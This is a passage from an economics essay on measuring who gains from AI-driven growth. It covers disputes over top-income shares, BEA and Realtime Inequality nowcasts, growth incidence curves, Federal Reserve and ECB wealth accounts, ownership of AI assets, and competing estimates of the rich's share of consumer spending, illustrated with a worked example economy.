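| Earnings in retirement accounts | 6.7 | 6% | 10% | 0.3 |
| Retained profits of other corporations | 3.1 | 28% | 33% | 0.2 |

This breakdown comes from one side of the argument. Still, several of its points are easy to check.

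Excess depreciation arises when tax law lets a business write off equipment faster than the equipment loses value. If a partnership earns 100 before depreciation, buys servers for 100, and can deduct the full cost immediately, its taxable income is zero. If the servers lose 33 in value in the first year, the partnership really earned 67. National income includes the 67, but it doesn't appear on any tax return.

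Piketty and colleagues calculate that US partnerships deducted $589 billion for depreciation in 2019, $411 billion more than the $178 billion in value that BEA estimates their assets lost. Sole proprietors, who run unincorporated businesses by themselves, deducted slightly less than their assets lost in value. Auten and Splinter nevertheless assigned 78% of the combined excess according to sole proprietors' deductions. The top 1% earns only about 15% of sole proprietors' income, compared with 60% to 70% of partnership income.

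Piketty and colleagues assign the excess first to partners who report losses, reasoning that these are mostly paper losses, and then in proportion to reported profits. They give the example of Steve Ballmer, who bought the Los Angeles Clippers for $2 billion in 2014 and reported about $700 million in losses over the next few years by writing off the team. When they varied their assumptions about losses and who owns the partnerships, the top 1%'s share of the excess ranged from 55% to 72%.

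According to Clarke and Kopczuk, Auten and Splinter replied using data that link businesses' tax returns to their owners. They estimated the top 1%'s share of total depreciation, adjusted it to approximate the excess, and got a result close to their original one. Clarke and Kopczuk consider neither approach perfect. The partnerships with the most equipment may not belong to the people with the most partnership income, many of whom work in finance, and the linked data don't measure the excess directly. The criticism of Auten and Splinter's original method seems right, because sole proprietors had no excess depreciation to assign, but it doesn't prove that 65% is the correct figure.

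Assumptions about tax evasion affect the estimated level of inequality more than its growth. In Marginal Revolution's *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* (2023), Splinter objects that Piketty, Saez and Zucman assign about half of all underreported business income to the top 1% by reported income, whereas a 2012 study found that only 5% of underreporting belonged to that group. Such studies use random audits, and auditors miss a lot of underreporting. Iselin and Reck (2024), in *Comment on "Income Inequality in the United States"*, argue that Auten and Splinter's results depend on an assumption about undetected evasion, which makes up two-thirds of the estimated total. Piketty and colleagues calculate that evasion explains only 0.2 points of the 3.8-point disagreement about the trend.

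Most of these arguments have little to do with AI. Sales taxes, for example, matter because Auten and Splinter add them to the pretax income of the people who pay them. Retained profits explain the smallest part of the gap in the table, but they could matter much more in an AI boom. Large AI investors usually keep a good part of their profits. A corporation's retained profits also include the difference between its tax write-offs and real depreciation, unless it pays that amount out.

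Auten and Splinter assign three-quarters of the retained profits on directly held shares in proportion to dividends, and the rest in proportion to capital gains that people realized by selling. This method assigns almost nothing to a founder who sells few shares and whose company pays no dividend. Piketty and colleagues estimate how much stock people own, half from dividends and half from realized gains, and then adjust the richest 400 people's holdings to match the Forbes list. They calculate that Jeff Bezos, Sergey Brin, Warren Buffett, Larry Page and Mark Zuckerberg were together entitled to about $16 billion of company profits in 2019. Leaving out that money accounts for nearly half of the 0.2 points.

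In Norway, where researchers can link companies to their owners, dividends turned out to be a poor guide to who owns retained profits, which supports the objection to using dividends. Clarke and Kopczuk note that the other team's estimates of stock ownership have a milder form of the same weakness, because they also rely on the capital income that people report. Piketty and colleagues accept that researchers can legitimately disagree about retained profits.

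The gap could grow quickly. Suppose AI companies' retained profits reached 5% of national income and 60% of those profits belonged to the top 1%. A method that assigned this group only 28% of them would understate its share of national income by 1.6 percentage points, eight times the difference that retained profits made in 2019.

The same uncertainty applies to who receives the additional 130 of capital income in the example economy. The richest household actually receives 70% of it, but an analyst who has to guess might assume a different share.

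| Part of the additional 130 assigned to the richest household | Richest household's growth | Other nine households' growth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21% | 18% |
| 70% | 29% | 12% |
| 90% | 36% | 7% |

National income grows by 19% in every row. Almost everyone gains similarly in the first row, while a single household takes most of the gain in the last.

How researchers assign government services to households may also become important if governments tax AI profits and spend the money on the public. Auten and Splinter assign half of spending on services such as defense, police, schools and roads equally to each person, which came to about $4,500 a head in 2019. Piketty and colleagues assign all of it in proportion to other posttax income. This difference makes Auten and Splinter's estimate of the top 1%'s posttax income share about 1.5 points lower than Piketty and colleagues'. If a government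 spent a new AI tax on roads, poorer households would appear to gain much more under Auten and Splinter's method.

Clarke and Kopczuk do not choose among the main published series on the top 1%'s income share. Estimates for recent years range from less than 9% to almost 25%, partly because the series measure different things. They recommend treating such estimates as bounds. To track AI-driven growth, it makes sense to report growth in household income under at least two ways of assigning retained profits, and to keep each method constant over time.

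### Getting the figures sooner

Figures on who received the income usually take much longer to appear than GDP.

| Series | Income it divides | Smallest top group | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | Household income | Top 0.01% | About 3 years |
| BEA, annual accounts | Personal income | Top 1% | 1 year, with better data a year later |
| BEA, nowcast | Personal income | Top 20% | 1 month in principle |
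| Realtime Inequality | National income | Top 0.01% | About 2 months after a quarter |

The US Congressional Budget Office published its estimates of the 2022 household income distribution in January 2026 (Conversable Economist, *Snapshots of the US Income Distribution*, 2026). Any effect of AI on household incomes in 2025 would appear in this series around 2028.

On June 16, BEA (2026) released provisional figures for 2024 and a nowcast for 2025, which is an estimate of the recent past made before the usual data arrive. BEA gave only a range for the top 1% and top 5% in 2024 because that year's tax data were still missing. The federal shutdown in late 2025 delayed the release, so the nowcast came five months after the end of the year instead of one.

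| Households | Share of personal income, 2024 | Share, 2025 (nowcast) | Growth, 2025, before inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth | 5.3% | 5.2% | 4.1% |
| Second fifth | 9.5% | 9.6% | 5.8% |
| Middle fifth | 13.4% | 13.4% | 5.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 19.0% | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Richest fifth | 52.8% | 52.7% | 4.6% |

Equitable Growth (2026), a US nonprofit that funds research on growth and inequality, reported that income after inflation grew 1.5% for the poorest fifth of households, 2.7% for the middle three-fifths, 2.0% for the richest fifth and 2.1% on average. It concluded that the poorest households had fallen behind. This may be right, but the evidence is thin, because their slower growth reduced their share of total income by only about 0.04 percentage points. When Cornwall and Gindelsky tested BEA's method, they treated changes smaller than 0.1 points as no change.

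The nowcast uses an elastic net, a regression that shrinks the weight of each predictor and drops those that add little. The predictors are national totals, such as wages, business owners' income, interest and dividends, and unemployment benefits, each as a share of personal income. The model first predicts the Gini coefficient, a measure of overall inequality. It then predicts the share of income going to each fifth of households, using the predicted Gini coefficient, the national totals and the fifths' shares in the previous two years.

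In one test, the nowcasting model estimated the 2020 Gini coefficient at 42.00, close to the 42.06 in later data despite that year's turbulence. It did less well in 2022, when it underestimated the recovery at the bottom and top of the income distribution, although the figures it was tested against were provisional. In the published version of *Nowcasting Distributional National Accounts for the United States*, Cornwall and Gindelsky (2025) report that the model got the direction of change right at least 90% of the time for 2020–2023.

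AI could cause errors that these tests would not have revealed. Suppose it raises engineers' pay by $50 billion and lowers clerks' pay by $50 billion. Total wages don't change, so neither does the wage figure in the model. The model also relies heavily on earlier shares, which contributed about half of each prediction in the version that Cornwall and Gindelsky examined most closely. It was fitted to only about two dozen yearly observations, and AI affected few of them.

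Realtime Inequality, a website that Blanchet, Saez and Zucman run, handles this better for wages. It starts with yearly files that divide all national income among adults and rescales each type of income to the latest national total. It then updates the distribution of pay with monthly household surveys for the bottom 90% and average wages by industry and county for the top. Average pay in the best-paid combinations, such as internet publishing in Santa Clara County, closely tracks the pay of the top 1% of workers. A jump in pay at AI companies would therefore probably show up within months.

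For capital income, Blanchet and colleagues update the total of each type but hold its distribution fixed. If corporate profits double, the estimate doubles everyone's profits. They argue that ownership changes slowly, which is usually true. But if profits shifted from companies with millions of shareholders to a few closely held AI developers, the estimates would spread the new profits as widely as the old ones until new annual data arrived. In tests going back to 1976, the method correctly predicted whether a group's income would rise or fall about 80% to 90% of the time, but Cornwall and Gindelsky found significant errors in volatile periods.

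BEA doesn't publish its own quarterly distribution of personal income. In *The Feasibility of a Quarterly Distribution of Personal Income*, Fixler, Gindelsky and Kornfeld (2021) cite the lack of quarterly data on individual households and the inability to follow the same households over time as main obstacles. Rescaling the previous year's distribution to the new totals worked well in normal years but underestimated inequality in recessions.

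Statistical offices elsewhere mostly use microsimulation, which applies a country's tax and benefit rules to a sample of households after updating their jobs and pay. The European Union's statistics office, Eurostat, publishes early estimates of this kind, and France, Sweden, Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia have used similar models. Cornwall and Gindelsky cite a review that found such estimates took 24 days on average to produce. Unlike the elastic net, these models can show how a new tax or benefit affects each household, but they also performed worse during the pandemic. BEA also publishes a version of its figures that follows OECD guidelines, to help with comparisons between countries.

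Timely figures also make it easier to blame AI for income changes that have other causes. Equitable Growth's *Personal Income in the United States nudges up in May* (2026) reports that total personal income fell 0.76% over six months, and that households below the median lost the most. The main cause was a fall in government benefits after enhanced health insurance subsidies ended. Factor income excludes these benefits, so comparing it with personal income would help separate a policy change from a fall in earnings.

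### Growth incidence curves

A growth incidence curve uses these accounts to show which households gained. The horizontal axis ranks households from the poorest tenth to the richest, and the vertical axis gives each tenth's income growth between two dates. The curve slopes down if poorer households' incomes grew by a larger percentage, and it is flat if every tenth's income grew at the same rate.

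To draw a growth incidence curve, BEA averages the income of each tenth of the distribution in the first and last years, then divides the percentage change by the number of years. It adjusts incomes for household size and inflation, now using a separate price index for each tenth. The latest curves, in BEA's *Distribution of U.S. Personal Income*, cover 2000 to 2024. Average income grew about 1.7% a year. The bottom few tenths gained about 2.0% a year and the upper ones about 1.4%, except for the richest tenth, which gained slightly more than average.

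This downward slope comes largely from the last few years. Average growth was about 1.4% a year in 2000–2007 and 0.9% in 2008–2015, and the curves for those years were much flatter. Growth reached 2.1% a year in 2016–2024, helped by fast wage growth among low-paid workers and by pandemic benefits. Between 2019 and 2024, the bottom and top of the distribution gained more than average and the middle gained less.

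Equitable Growth's reading of the same US income data sounds less favorable. In 2024, the top tenth of households had their largest share of personal income since the series began in 2000. Over that period, their share rose 2.1 percentage points, while the bottom half's rose 0.3 points and the share of households in between fell 2.4. Both accounts are correct, because the poorest tenths have so little income that even fast growth adds little to their share.

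The same analysis shows why faster wage growth did not reduce inequality after 2019. Compared with before the pandemic, annual wage growth was about half a point higher for the bottom 90% and about 0.7 points lower for the top tenth. But the top tenth's interest and dividend income grew nearly 4% a year. In Equitable Growth's figures for 2026, this group receives 77% of all income from assets. If AI raises dividends and interest faster than pay, the same thing could happen on a larger scale.

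None of this is good evidence about AI yet. The curve ends in 2024, the pandemic dominates its final years, and personal income leaves out retained profits.

A curve for the example economy, based on national income, would rise steeply at the right end. Under BEA's method, the richest household's income grows 5.7% a year and the other nine's combined income grows 2.5%, compared with 3.8% for the whole economy. If the nine households' incomes all grew at the same rate, the average of the ten households' growth rates over five years would be 14%. Average income grows 19%, because adding up incomes first gives the richest household more weight. The 14% is closer to the typical household's growth, so a report that gives only average income growth will make the gains look more widely shared than they were.

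The curve also doesn't follow particular households, because BEA's survey data don't track the same ones over the years. Suppose an AI company founder's household earned 55 in year 0 and is the richest in year 5, while the household that used to be richest has fallen to 62, about the average of the nine households below the top. The founder's income has grown eightfold and the other household has lost 82% of its income, but the curve is the same as if neither had changed rank. If AI pushed well-paid office workers into the lower half of the distribution while other people took their places at the top, BEA's curve could look ordinary.

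## Finding out who owns the assets

Distributional national accounts show who receives the income an economy earns in a year. They miss much of what AI's owners have gained so far because national income excludes changes in asset prices. Investors who expect higher profits bid up share prices years before companies earn the money. To trace these gains, an analyst needs to know who owns the shares.

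Income inequality can fall while wealth inequality grows. According to the Federal Reserve's latest household survey, presented in *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026), the median family's income rose 7% after inflation while average income fell 6%, so income inequality decreased slightly. The gap in wealth grew over the same period, as Duprey (2026) notes in *The Richest 1% of Americans Own 88 Times More Stock*. Average income may have fallen partly because the 2022 survey measured income from 2021, when people made unusually large profits by selling shares.

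### Counting gains that owners have not cashed in

An unrealized gain is a rise in the value of an asset that the owner still holds. Haig-Simons income, the broadest definition of income, includes such gains. It equals what a household consumes in a year plus the change in its net worth (what it owns minus what it owes). A founder who earns a salary of 1, spends it all and sees her shares rise in value by 50 has a Haig-Simons income of 51.

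Only gains above inflation should count, and retained profits should not count twice. Suppose again that an AI company earns 100, pays out 10, spends 90 on data centers and rises in value by 500. Its owners' income is 510, the dividends plus the rise in value. Adding the 90 would count it twice, because the new data centers are part of the reason the shares are worth more.

The main argument for counting unrealized gains is that owners can use them, by selling a few shares or borrowing against their holdings. Furman estimates that higher share prices have added as much to US GDP as the data center buildout has, which suggests that owners do use these gains. The gains are also very large. Ensign and Lahart (2026), in *The Gap Between the Rich and the Very, Very Rich*, a Wall Street Journal analysis of Federal Reserve data, calculate that the richest 0.1% of Americans have gained $14.5 trillion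 since the end of 2019, about $10 trillion of it from stocks and mutual funds.

A higher share price doesn't always mean that anyone can consume more. If interest rates fall, investors will pay more for the same dividends, but an owner who never sells receives no more than before. Share prices can also rise at workers' expense. Suppose a company's shares gain 100 because investors expect it to replace staff and keep 100 that would have gone to wages. The country is no richer, but Haig-Simons income rises by 100 this year because net worth excludes the value of future pay. The workers' loss appears only later, as their wages fall. An analyst who adds this year's share gains to national income and then adds the profits when they arrive counts the same money twice.

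When AI shares fell in the autumn of 2026, the S&P 500 dropped nearly 10%, from about 7,820 in the second week of October, near its record, to about 7,060 by late November. The Nasdaq 100, which gives more weight to technology companies, fell 17%. The Fed's figures imply that US households owned roughly $65 trillion in corporate equities and mutual funds at the end of June. If all of it fell as much as the S&P 500, households lost about $6.3 trillion, or three-quarters of US quarterly output, with the top 1% losing about $3.2 trillion and the entire bottom half about $37 billion. These figures are rough, partly because the total includes private companies that have no market price.

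National income excludes this loss. Haig-Simons income would collapse, even though data centers could do the same work in November as in October, so one year's gains are a poor guide to living standards. The fall would also have lowered the top 1%'s share of wealth from 32.5% to about 31.9% without making anyone else richer. Similarly, that share fell to its lowest point in the past five years, 29.3%, in the third quarter of 2022, after a long slide in share prices.

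It makes sense to average unrealized gains over several years and report them on a separate line next to national income. If residents' shares in the example economy rise in value by 300 in year 5, beyond what retained profits explain, and fall by 300 in year 6, while nothing else changes, the average gain over the two years is zero.

| Richest household's share of income | Year 5 | Year 6 | Both years |
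|---|---|---|---|
| National income | 44.4% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| Including unrealized gains | 50.3% | 33.4% | 44.4% |

### How the Federal Reserve divides up wealth

The main US source is the Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts, which give quarterly figures back to 1989. They combine national totals for each type of asset and debt, taken from the Financial Accounts, with data from the Survey of Consumer Finances, which is carried out every three years. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* describes the three steps for combining them.

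1. Economists reconcile the two sources, so that both measure the same things. Housing matches fairly well. Private businesses need large adjustments, and the survey doesn't measure promised pensions directly, so the economists estimate them from related answers.
2. They turn the three-yearly survey into quarterly figures, by interpolating between surveys and by forecasting for the quarters after the latest one.
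3. They calculate each group's share of every asset and debt, and apply it to the national total. If a group has 30% of the equities in the adjusted survey and the national total is $60 trillion, it gets $18 trillion.

Forecasting is a serious weakness of the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* for anyone studying AI. According to the release notes, every quarter after the third quarter of 2022 is extrapolated from the 2022 survey. ChatGPT came out that November, so the figures for the whole AI boom start from who owned what before it. The Fed released the 2025 survey on October 9, 2026, too late for the second-quarter wealth figures it had published three weeks earlier. Last time, the Fed took about two months to include a new survey, and the figures for recent years may change when it includes this one.

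| Households, second quarter of 2026 | Share of net worth | Share of equities and mutual funds |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 32.5% | 50.9% |
| Top 10%, including the top 1% | 68.9% | about 88% |
| Next 40% | 28.8% | about 11% |
| Bottom half | 2.3% | 0.6% |

The net worth figures come from Beren's *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (2026). Beren notes that the top 1%'s share is the highest since the series began. It was 30.8% in the third quarter of 2024, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Share of Net Worth Held by the Top 1%*. The equity figures for the top 1% and the bottom half come from International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026), and those for the top 10% come from Liverance's *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5* (2026).

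The bottom half's 0.6% is doubtful. FRED's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* showed 1.1% for the first quarter and for most of the previous year. Poorer households are unlikely to have sold half their shares in three months, so a revision probably explains most of the drop. The Fed has revised its estimates before. In 2023 it removed some of the data series behind its forecasts, which lowered the estimated wealth of poorer groups, and in 2024 it corrected an error in how it had distributed equities and several other assets. The top tenth's share is more reliable, since it was also 87.3% in the first-quarter figures.

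Stock ownership was already concentrated before AI. In FRED data, the share of all equities held by the 50th to 90th percentiles fell from 21.2% in 2002 to 11.0% in 2019. It rose to 12.4% by the end of 2022, then slipped to 11.6% by early 2026. The recent decline is small, and all the figures since 2022 depend on the Fed's forecasts.

The top 1% own $32.9 trillion in equities and the bottom half own $374 billion. With about 135 million households in the country, a 10% rise in share prices is worth about $2.4 million to the average household in the top 1% and about $550 to the average household in the bottom half. Percentage growth can obscure this gap. Ensign and Lahart point out that the bottom half's wealth has grown faster since 2019 than any other group's, because of house prices and pandemic relief, but it still totals only about $4 trillion.

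Households also depend more on share prices than they used to. Stocks made up a record 33% of their wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom (Axios, *Stocks drive record share of American wealth*, 2026). But only 19.0% of families owned individual companies' shares in the 2025 survey, with a typical holding of $30,000 (Beren, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly*, 2026).

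### The European Central Bank's accounts

The European Central Bank (ECB) publishes a similar dataset for the euro area, which Blatnik, Bobasu and colleagues describe in *Introducing the Distributional Wealth Accounts for euro area households*. The ECB links quarterly national totals to a household survey conducted in about 2010, 2013, 2017 and 2021, so its recent figures also rely on a survey from before the AI boom. It estimates that euro area households had €68.5 trillion in net wealth at the end of 2025.

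According to Positive Money, a campaign group that charted the ECB's data, the richest tenth held 57.2% of this wealth in 2024, up from 54.0% in 2009. Most of the increase came between 2009 and 2012, during the euro crisis. The bottom half held 5% at the end of 2023, according to African Eye Report's *New European Wealth Gauge Helps Policymakers Address Inequality*. By both measures, wealth appears to be more evenly distributed than in the United States, though the two central banks don't define wealth in exactly the same way.

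Differences within Europe are also large. Ireland's top tenth holds 49% of wealth and its bottom half 8.9%, and housing is the largest part of every group's wealth, according to the Irish Examiner's *Rising house evaluations drive net household wealth growth*. Belgium's top tenth holds 55% of wealth but 80% of listed shares, down from 90% in 2014, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgium's richest 10% have less net wealth than a decade ago*. Families whose wealth is mostly in their homes would probably gain little from a boom in AI shares.

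### What the ownership figures miss

**Pensions.** The equity figures exclude shares in workplace pension plans, which are distributed much more evenly. The top 1% hold about 12% of the wealth in defined contribution plans such as 401(k)s, according to FRED's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements* and its counterpart for the top 0.1%. Suppose households own $100 of shares directly and another $25 through such plans. If the top 1% hold 50.9% of the direct holdings and 12% of the shares in plans, they own 43% of the total, eight points less than their share of direct holdings.

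Defined benefit plans promise a fixed pension, so if their AI shares double in value, a retired teacher still receives the same amount. The gain goes to the employer or government, which can then pay less into the plan. Counting these shares as workers' property would exaggerate how much workers gain from an AI boom, although it would be right to count the promised pensions as their wealth.

**Foreign owners.** The Fed's ownership percentages are based only on what US households own. Foreigners own many shares in American AI companies, and Americans own shares in foreign ones such as TSMC. The bottom half's 0.6% of equities is therefore 0.6% of the equities US households own, and may be a smaller fraction of the companies themselves. In the example economy, the nine households receive 30% of residents' capital income in year 5 but only 26% of all capital income, because foreign owners receive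 60.

**Foundations.** When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation received about 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. No household owns the foundation's stake, so household wealth data leave it out. The foundation's directors control the stake but don't own it, so it isn't part of their wealth. Who benefits from it depends on what the foundation spends money on.

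**Private AI companies.** The Fed's equity category includes private corporations as well as listed ones, so headlines about who owns "the stock market" are partly about family firms. The value of private AI developers is especially uncertain. If an investor pays $10 million for 1% of a company, the press will report that the company is worth $1 billion, although only $10 million has changed hands. Investors in the latest round often have the right to get their money back first, which makes their shares worth more than those held by staff.

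Household surveys depend on owners to value their own companies. *Rates of return on private and public businesses* (Bricker, Moore and Volz, 2025) compared survey data on private firms with outside totals before using them. Such a check can show that the total is about right, but not whether an individual owner's estimate is accurate.

The Survey of Consumer Finances deliberately leaves out the 400 richest Americans on the Forbes list, so the Fed's economists reweight it to include their wealth. Forbes must estimate the value of private companies. These adjustments and estimates matter more as wealth becomes more concentrated at the very top. *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the wealth of the top 0.1% has more than doubled since 2019, while that of the rest of the top 1% grew 68%.

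**Values that come from models.** Between surveys, the Fed's economists estimate what some assets are worth and who owns them. Suppose the top tenth of households owns $88 of every $100 in shares, including $22 in AI companies, and everyone else owns $12, including $1 in AI companies. If AI shares triple and nothing else changes, the top tenth's portion rises from 88% to 90.4%. An estimate that assumed every household's shares grew at the same rate would still show 88%. The 2025 survey should show whether this kind of error has built up since 2022.

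### How much of AI belongs to the other nine-tenths

No agency publishes the share of AI-related assets that belongs to households outside the top tenth, but an analyst can estimate it. The analyst first decides which assets count, which might include all of Nvidia but only the part of Microsoft's value that matches AI's share of its profit. Next, the analyst divides these assets among types of holder and estimates how much of each type's holdings belongs to the bottom nine-tenths of households. In the table below, only the 12% comes from the Fed's data, and the other figures are invented.

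| Holder | AI assets | Part outside the top tenth | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households, as shares and funds | 40 | 12% | 4.8 |
| Defined contribution plans | 12 | 45% | 5.4 |
| Founders, staff and investors in private AI companies | 10 | 2% | 0.2 |
| Foreign owners | 25 | – | 0 |
| Defined benefit plans, foundations and others | 13 | – | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 10.4 |

The bottom nine-tenths of households own 10.4% of all the assets, or 16.8% of the 62% that US households own. More than half of their share comes through retirement plans, so leaving those out would be a serious mistake. The 12% figure is uncertain because the survey doesn't record which companies' shares people own. If the true figure for AI shares were 8% or 16%, their share of all the assets would be 8.8% or 12.0%. The Fed's 12% already covers private corporations, so an analyst who gives private AI companies their own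 row should raise that figure slightly. If AI systems ever accumulated capital of their own, the table would need another row for assets that no person controls.

A public fund could change the result much more than any of these corrections. Alaska, for example, invests part of its oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. Suppose a government fund acquired 20% of every holder's AI assets and gave all households an equal claim on the fund. The bottom nine-tenths of households would then own 8.3% of AI assets directly (80% of their original 10.4%) and 18% through the fund (90% of its 20%), or 26.3% in total.

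Household wealth data would not show this increase, because the fund belongs to the government. The analyst would have to add it and choose how to divide it among households. Dividing it equally is justified only if the fund pays equal dividends. If it pays for public services instead, the right division depends on who uses them. Who gains also depends on how the fund got the assets. If the government borrowed to buy them, taxpayers owe the debt and gain only what the shares earn above the interest. If companies handed over new shares as a tax, the existing owners paid for them.

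### Spreading ownership in the example economy

In the example economy, the richest household receives 70% of residents' capital income, and the other nine households' income grows by 12%. If all ten households had owned equal parts of the capital in both years, each would have received a tenth of the capital income.

| | Year 0 | Year 5 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest household | 165 | 185.5 | 12% |
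| Other nine households | 675 | 814.5 | 21% |
| – from pay | 405 | 427.5 | 6% |
| – from capital | 270 | 387 | 43% |
| Net national income | 840 | 1,000 | 19% |

The nine households now gain 21%, although GDP, workers' pay and the labor share are the same as before. Capital income makes up 40% of their income in year 0 instead of 18%, so its faster growth helps them more. A falling labor share harms workers far less when they own much of the capital.

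This comparison works only if ownership is the same in both years. If ownership had become equal between year 0 and year 5, the nine households' income would have grown from 495 to 814.5, or by 65%, but 258 of that increase would have been a transfer from the richest household rather than growth.

A public fund would have a smaller effect than equal ownership. If it held 20% of residents' capital in both years and paid every household the same dividend, the nine households would gain 14.5%. If the government set it up between the two years, the households would gain 23%, and a transfer of 52 would account for almost half of that gain.

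All these figures assume that spreading ownership would not affect investment. It might reduce investment, because poorer households tend to spend more of any extra income, and residents' saving of 140 pays for most of the economy's net investment in year 5. If it did, income would grow more slowly in later years, but the nine households would consume more in the meantime.

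## Measuring what households consume and the prices they pay

In the example economy, the nine households below the richest one consumed 480 in year 0 and 525 in year 5. Their consumption grew by 9%, while their income grew by 12%. Whether they live 9% better also depends on how the prices of the things they buy have changed.

### Consumption or income

People live on what they consume, which is usually steadier than their income. Suppose a builder earns 60 one year and 20 the next, and spends 40 in both. Income figures would show a prosperous year followed by a year of poverty, although the builder's life hardly changed. Income figures also make retired people who live off their savings look poorer than they are.

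Spending also reflects what people expect. An office worker who loses her job to AI but expects to find a similar one will draw on her savings and spend about as much as before. If she expects her pay to be permanently lower, she will spend less. A lasting fall in consumption is therefore better evidence of lasting harm than one year of low income.

Consumption can overstate how well households are doing, because they can keep up their spending for a time by borrowing or using up savings. In September 2026, Americans' disposable income rose by $52.7 billion while their spending rose by $113.1 billion, according to *美国前1%家庭，已坐拥32.5%财富* (格隆, 2026), a Chinese article on US wealth. After inflation, disposable income fell by 0.3%. One month is too short to establish a trend, but if spending kept growing faster than income, consumption data would show gains that households could not sustain.

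The remedy is to report saving next to consumption. In the example, the nine households' saving rises from 15 to 31.5, so they are not living beyond their means. BEA and BLS jointly publish the distribution of income, consumption and saving across US households, but only for 2004–2023.

Household spending also leaves out most public services. In *Distributional National Accounts*, Grilli and Zwijnenburg (2026) add government services such as health care and education to household purchases in eleven OECD countries. They find that these services matter for how living standards change, but that the size of the effect varies widely across countries and income groups. If a government taxed AI profits and spent the money on schools, figures on household purchases would miss the benefit to households.

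Measures of consumption also leave out the wealth and power of people who don't spend their gains. The most practical objection to these measures is that nobody has good data on what rich people spend.

### Who does the spending

US statisticians know roughly how much consumers spend in total but are much less sure who spends it. Recent estimates of the richest tenth's share range from about 23% to nearly half.

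The lowest estimate of the richest tenth's share of spending comes from the BLS Consumer Expenditure Survey, which interviews about 20,000 households on their large and regular purchases and has about 11,000 keep a diary of small ones. The share was 22.9% in 2024, down from 23.5% in 2014, according to a Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026).

That is probably too low. People forget what they spend on alcohol and media subscriptions, and those with the highest incomes are the most reluctant to answer. In the Dallas Fed article *Consumption concentration may be up, adding slightly to economic fragility*, Hoham and Yang point out that the richest fifth receives about 47% of income in this survey but 60% in the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances, which covers the rich better. Since this survey misses so much of rich people's income, it must also miss some of their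 spending.

In *Distribution of Personal Consumption Expenditures*, economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics try to correct the survey by fitting it to the national accounts. They match the survey's spending to the accounts' categories and add what others pay on a household's behalf, such as employers' health insurance contributions. They then raise spending in the top 5% to allow for underreporting, and scale each of 150 categories up to the national total.

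*Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?* (Horwich, 2026), a Minneapolis Fed review of the competing measures, reports that the richest tenth accounted for 25.7% of consumer spending in 2023, compared with 26.3% in 2000. A K-shaped economy is one in which rich households pull away from everyone else. *A Distributional Approach to U.S. Personal Consumption Expenditures* (2024) estimates the richest fifth's share at 39.4% to 41.6% over 2017–2021.

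As with BEA's income figures, scaling everyone up in proportion can't correct for missing rich people. Only the adjustment at the top and the added categories change how spending is distributed across households. Horwich treats the 25.7% as the share of the highest earners, but BLS ranks households by what they spend, which tends to give a larger share because the top group then consists of the biggest spenders. Hoham and Yang put the spending share of the richest tenth by income at only about 20% in the data that BLS and BEA produce together.

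The highest estimates of the top 10% of earners' share of US consumer spending come from the credit-rating company Moody's, which infers spending instead of measuring it. It estimates each group's disposable income and subtracts its saving, which it derives from Federal Reserve wealth data. Bloomberg's *Top 10% of Earners Drive a Growing Share of US Consumer Spending* (2025) reported the widely repeated figure of 49.2% for the second quarter of 2025. Moody's later changed its treatment of taxes, and its estimate for all of 2025 is 45.8%.

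Under this method, any error in income or saving carries over into the spending estimate. The economist Antoine Levy objects to the result, according to Advisor Perspectives, because the richest tenth probably receives 30% to 37% of income after taxes and benefits. That group also saves a larger share of its income than other people do, so its share of spending should be lower than its share of income.

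Suppose disposable income is 100 and households save 5, so they spend 95. If the richest tenth receives 37 and does 45.8% of the spending, it spends 43.5, or 6.5 more than its income. Everyone else receives 63 and spends 51.5, so the poorer nine-tenths save 18% of their income while the richest tenth runs down its wealth. Some rich people do live by selling shares or borrowing against them, so the richest tenth could spend more than Levy's reasoning allows, but it is hard to believe that the group as a whole spends more than its income.

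Mark Zandi, who produces the Moody's figures, has said he trusts the upward trend more than the level. Hoham and Yang repeated his method, accounting for each household's taxes. They found that the richest fifth did 57% of the spending on average from 2020 to mid-2025, up from 53% in the 1990s. That four-point rise was smaller than the ten-point rise in the group's share of wealth.

In October 2026 the Federal Reserve published *Measuring Spending in the Survey of Consumer Finances* (Devens, 2026). According to 格隆, the study found that the top tenth of households accounts for about 28% of spending, whether ranked by income or by wealth. Horwich had worried that ranking by income overlooks people with large fortunes and modest incomes, but this result suggests that they don't change the share much.

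The choice of estimate affects what an analyst concludes about households outside the richest tenth. Suppose total consumption grows 3% in a year and other evidence shows that the richest tenth's spending grew 6%.

| Estimate | Richest tenth's share | Average spending, as a multiple of other households' | Growth left for the other nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLS survey | 22.9% | 2.7 | 2.1% |
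| BLS survey fitted to national accounts | 25.7% | 3.1 | 2.0% |
| Federal Reserve survey | 28% | 3.5 | 1.8% |
| Moody's | 45.8% | 7.6 | 0.5% |

Most households share in the growth under the first three estimates but barely gain under the last. The 28% estimate seems the best of the four because it comes from a survey that deliberately oversamples rich households. The true figure could plausibly be a third, but it is unlikely to be close to half.

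The trend in the rich's share of spending is harder to judge. A survey that misses the rich could show a flat share even if their spending rose sharply, so the steady BLS figures are weak evidence that nothing has changed. Moody's figures do respond to stock prices, but the wealth data behind them are volatile and subject to revision, so a jump in one quarter may be noise. Moody's also found that the richest tenth's spending rose 62% between the third quarters of 2020 and 2025, but that period starts from a low point in the pandemic, when people had cut back on traveling and eating out.

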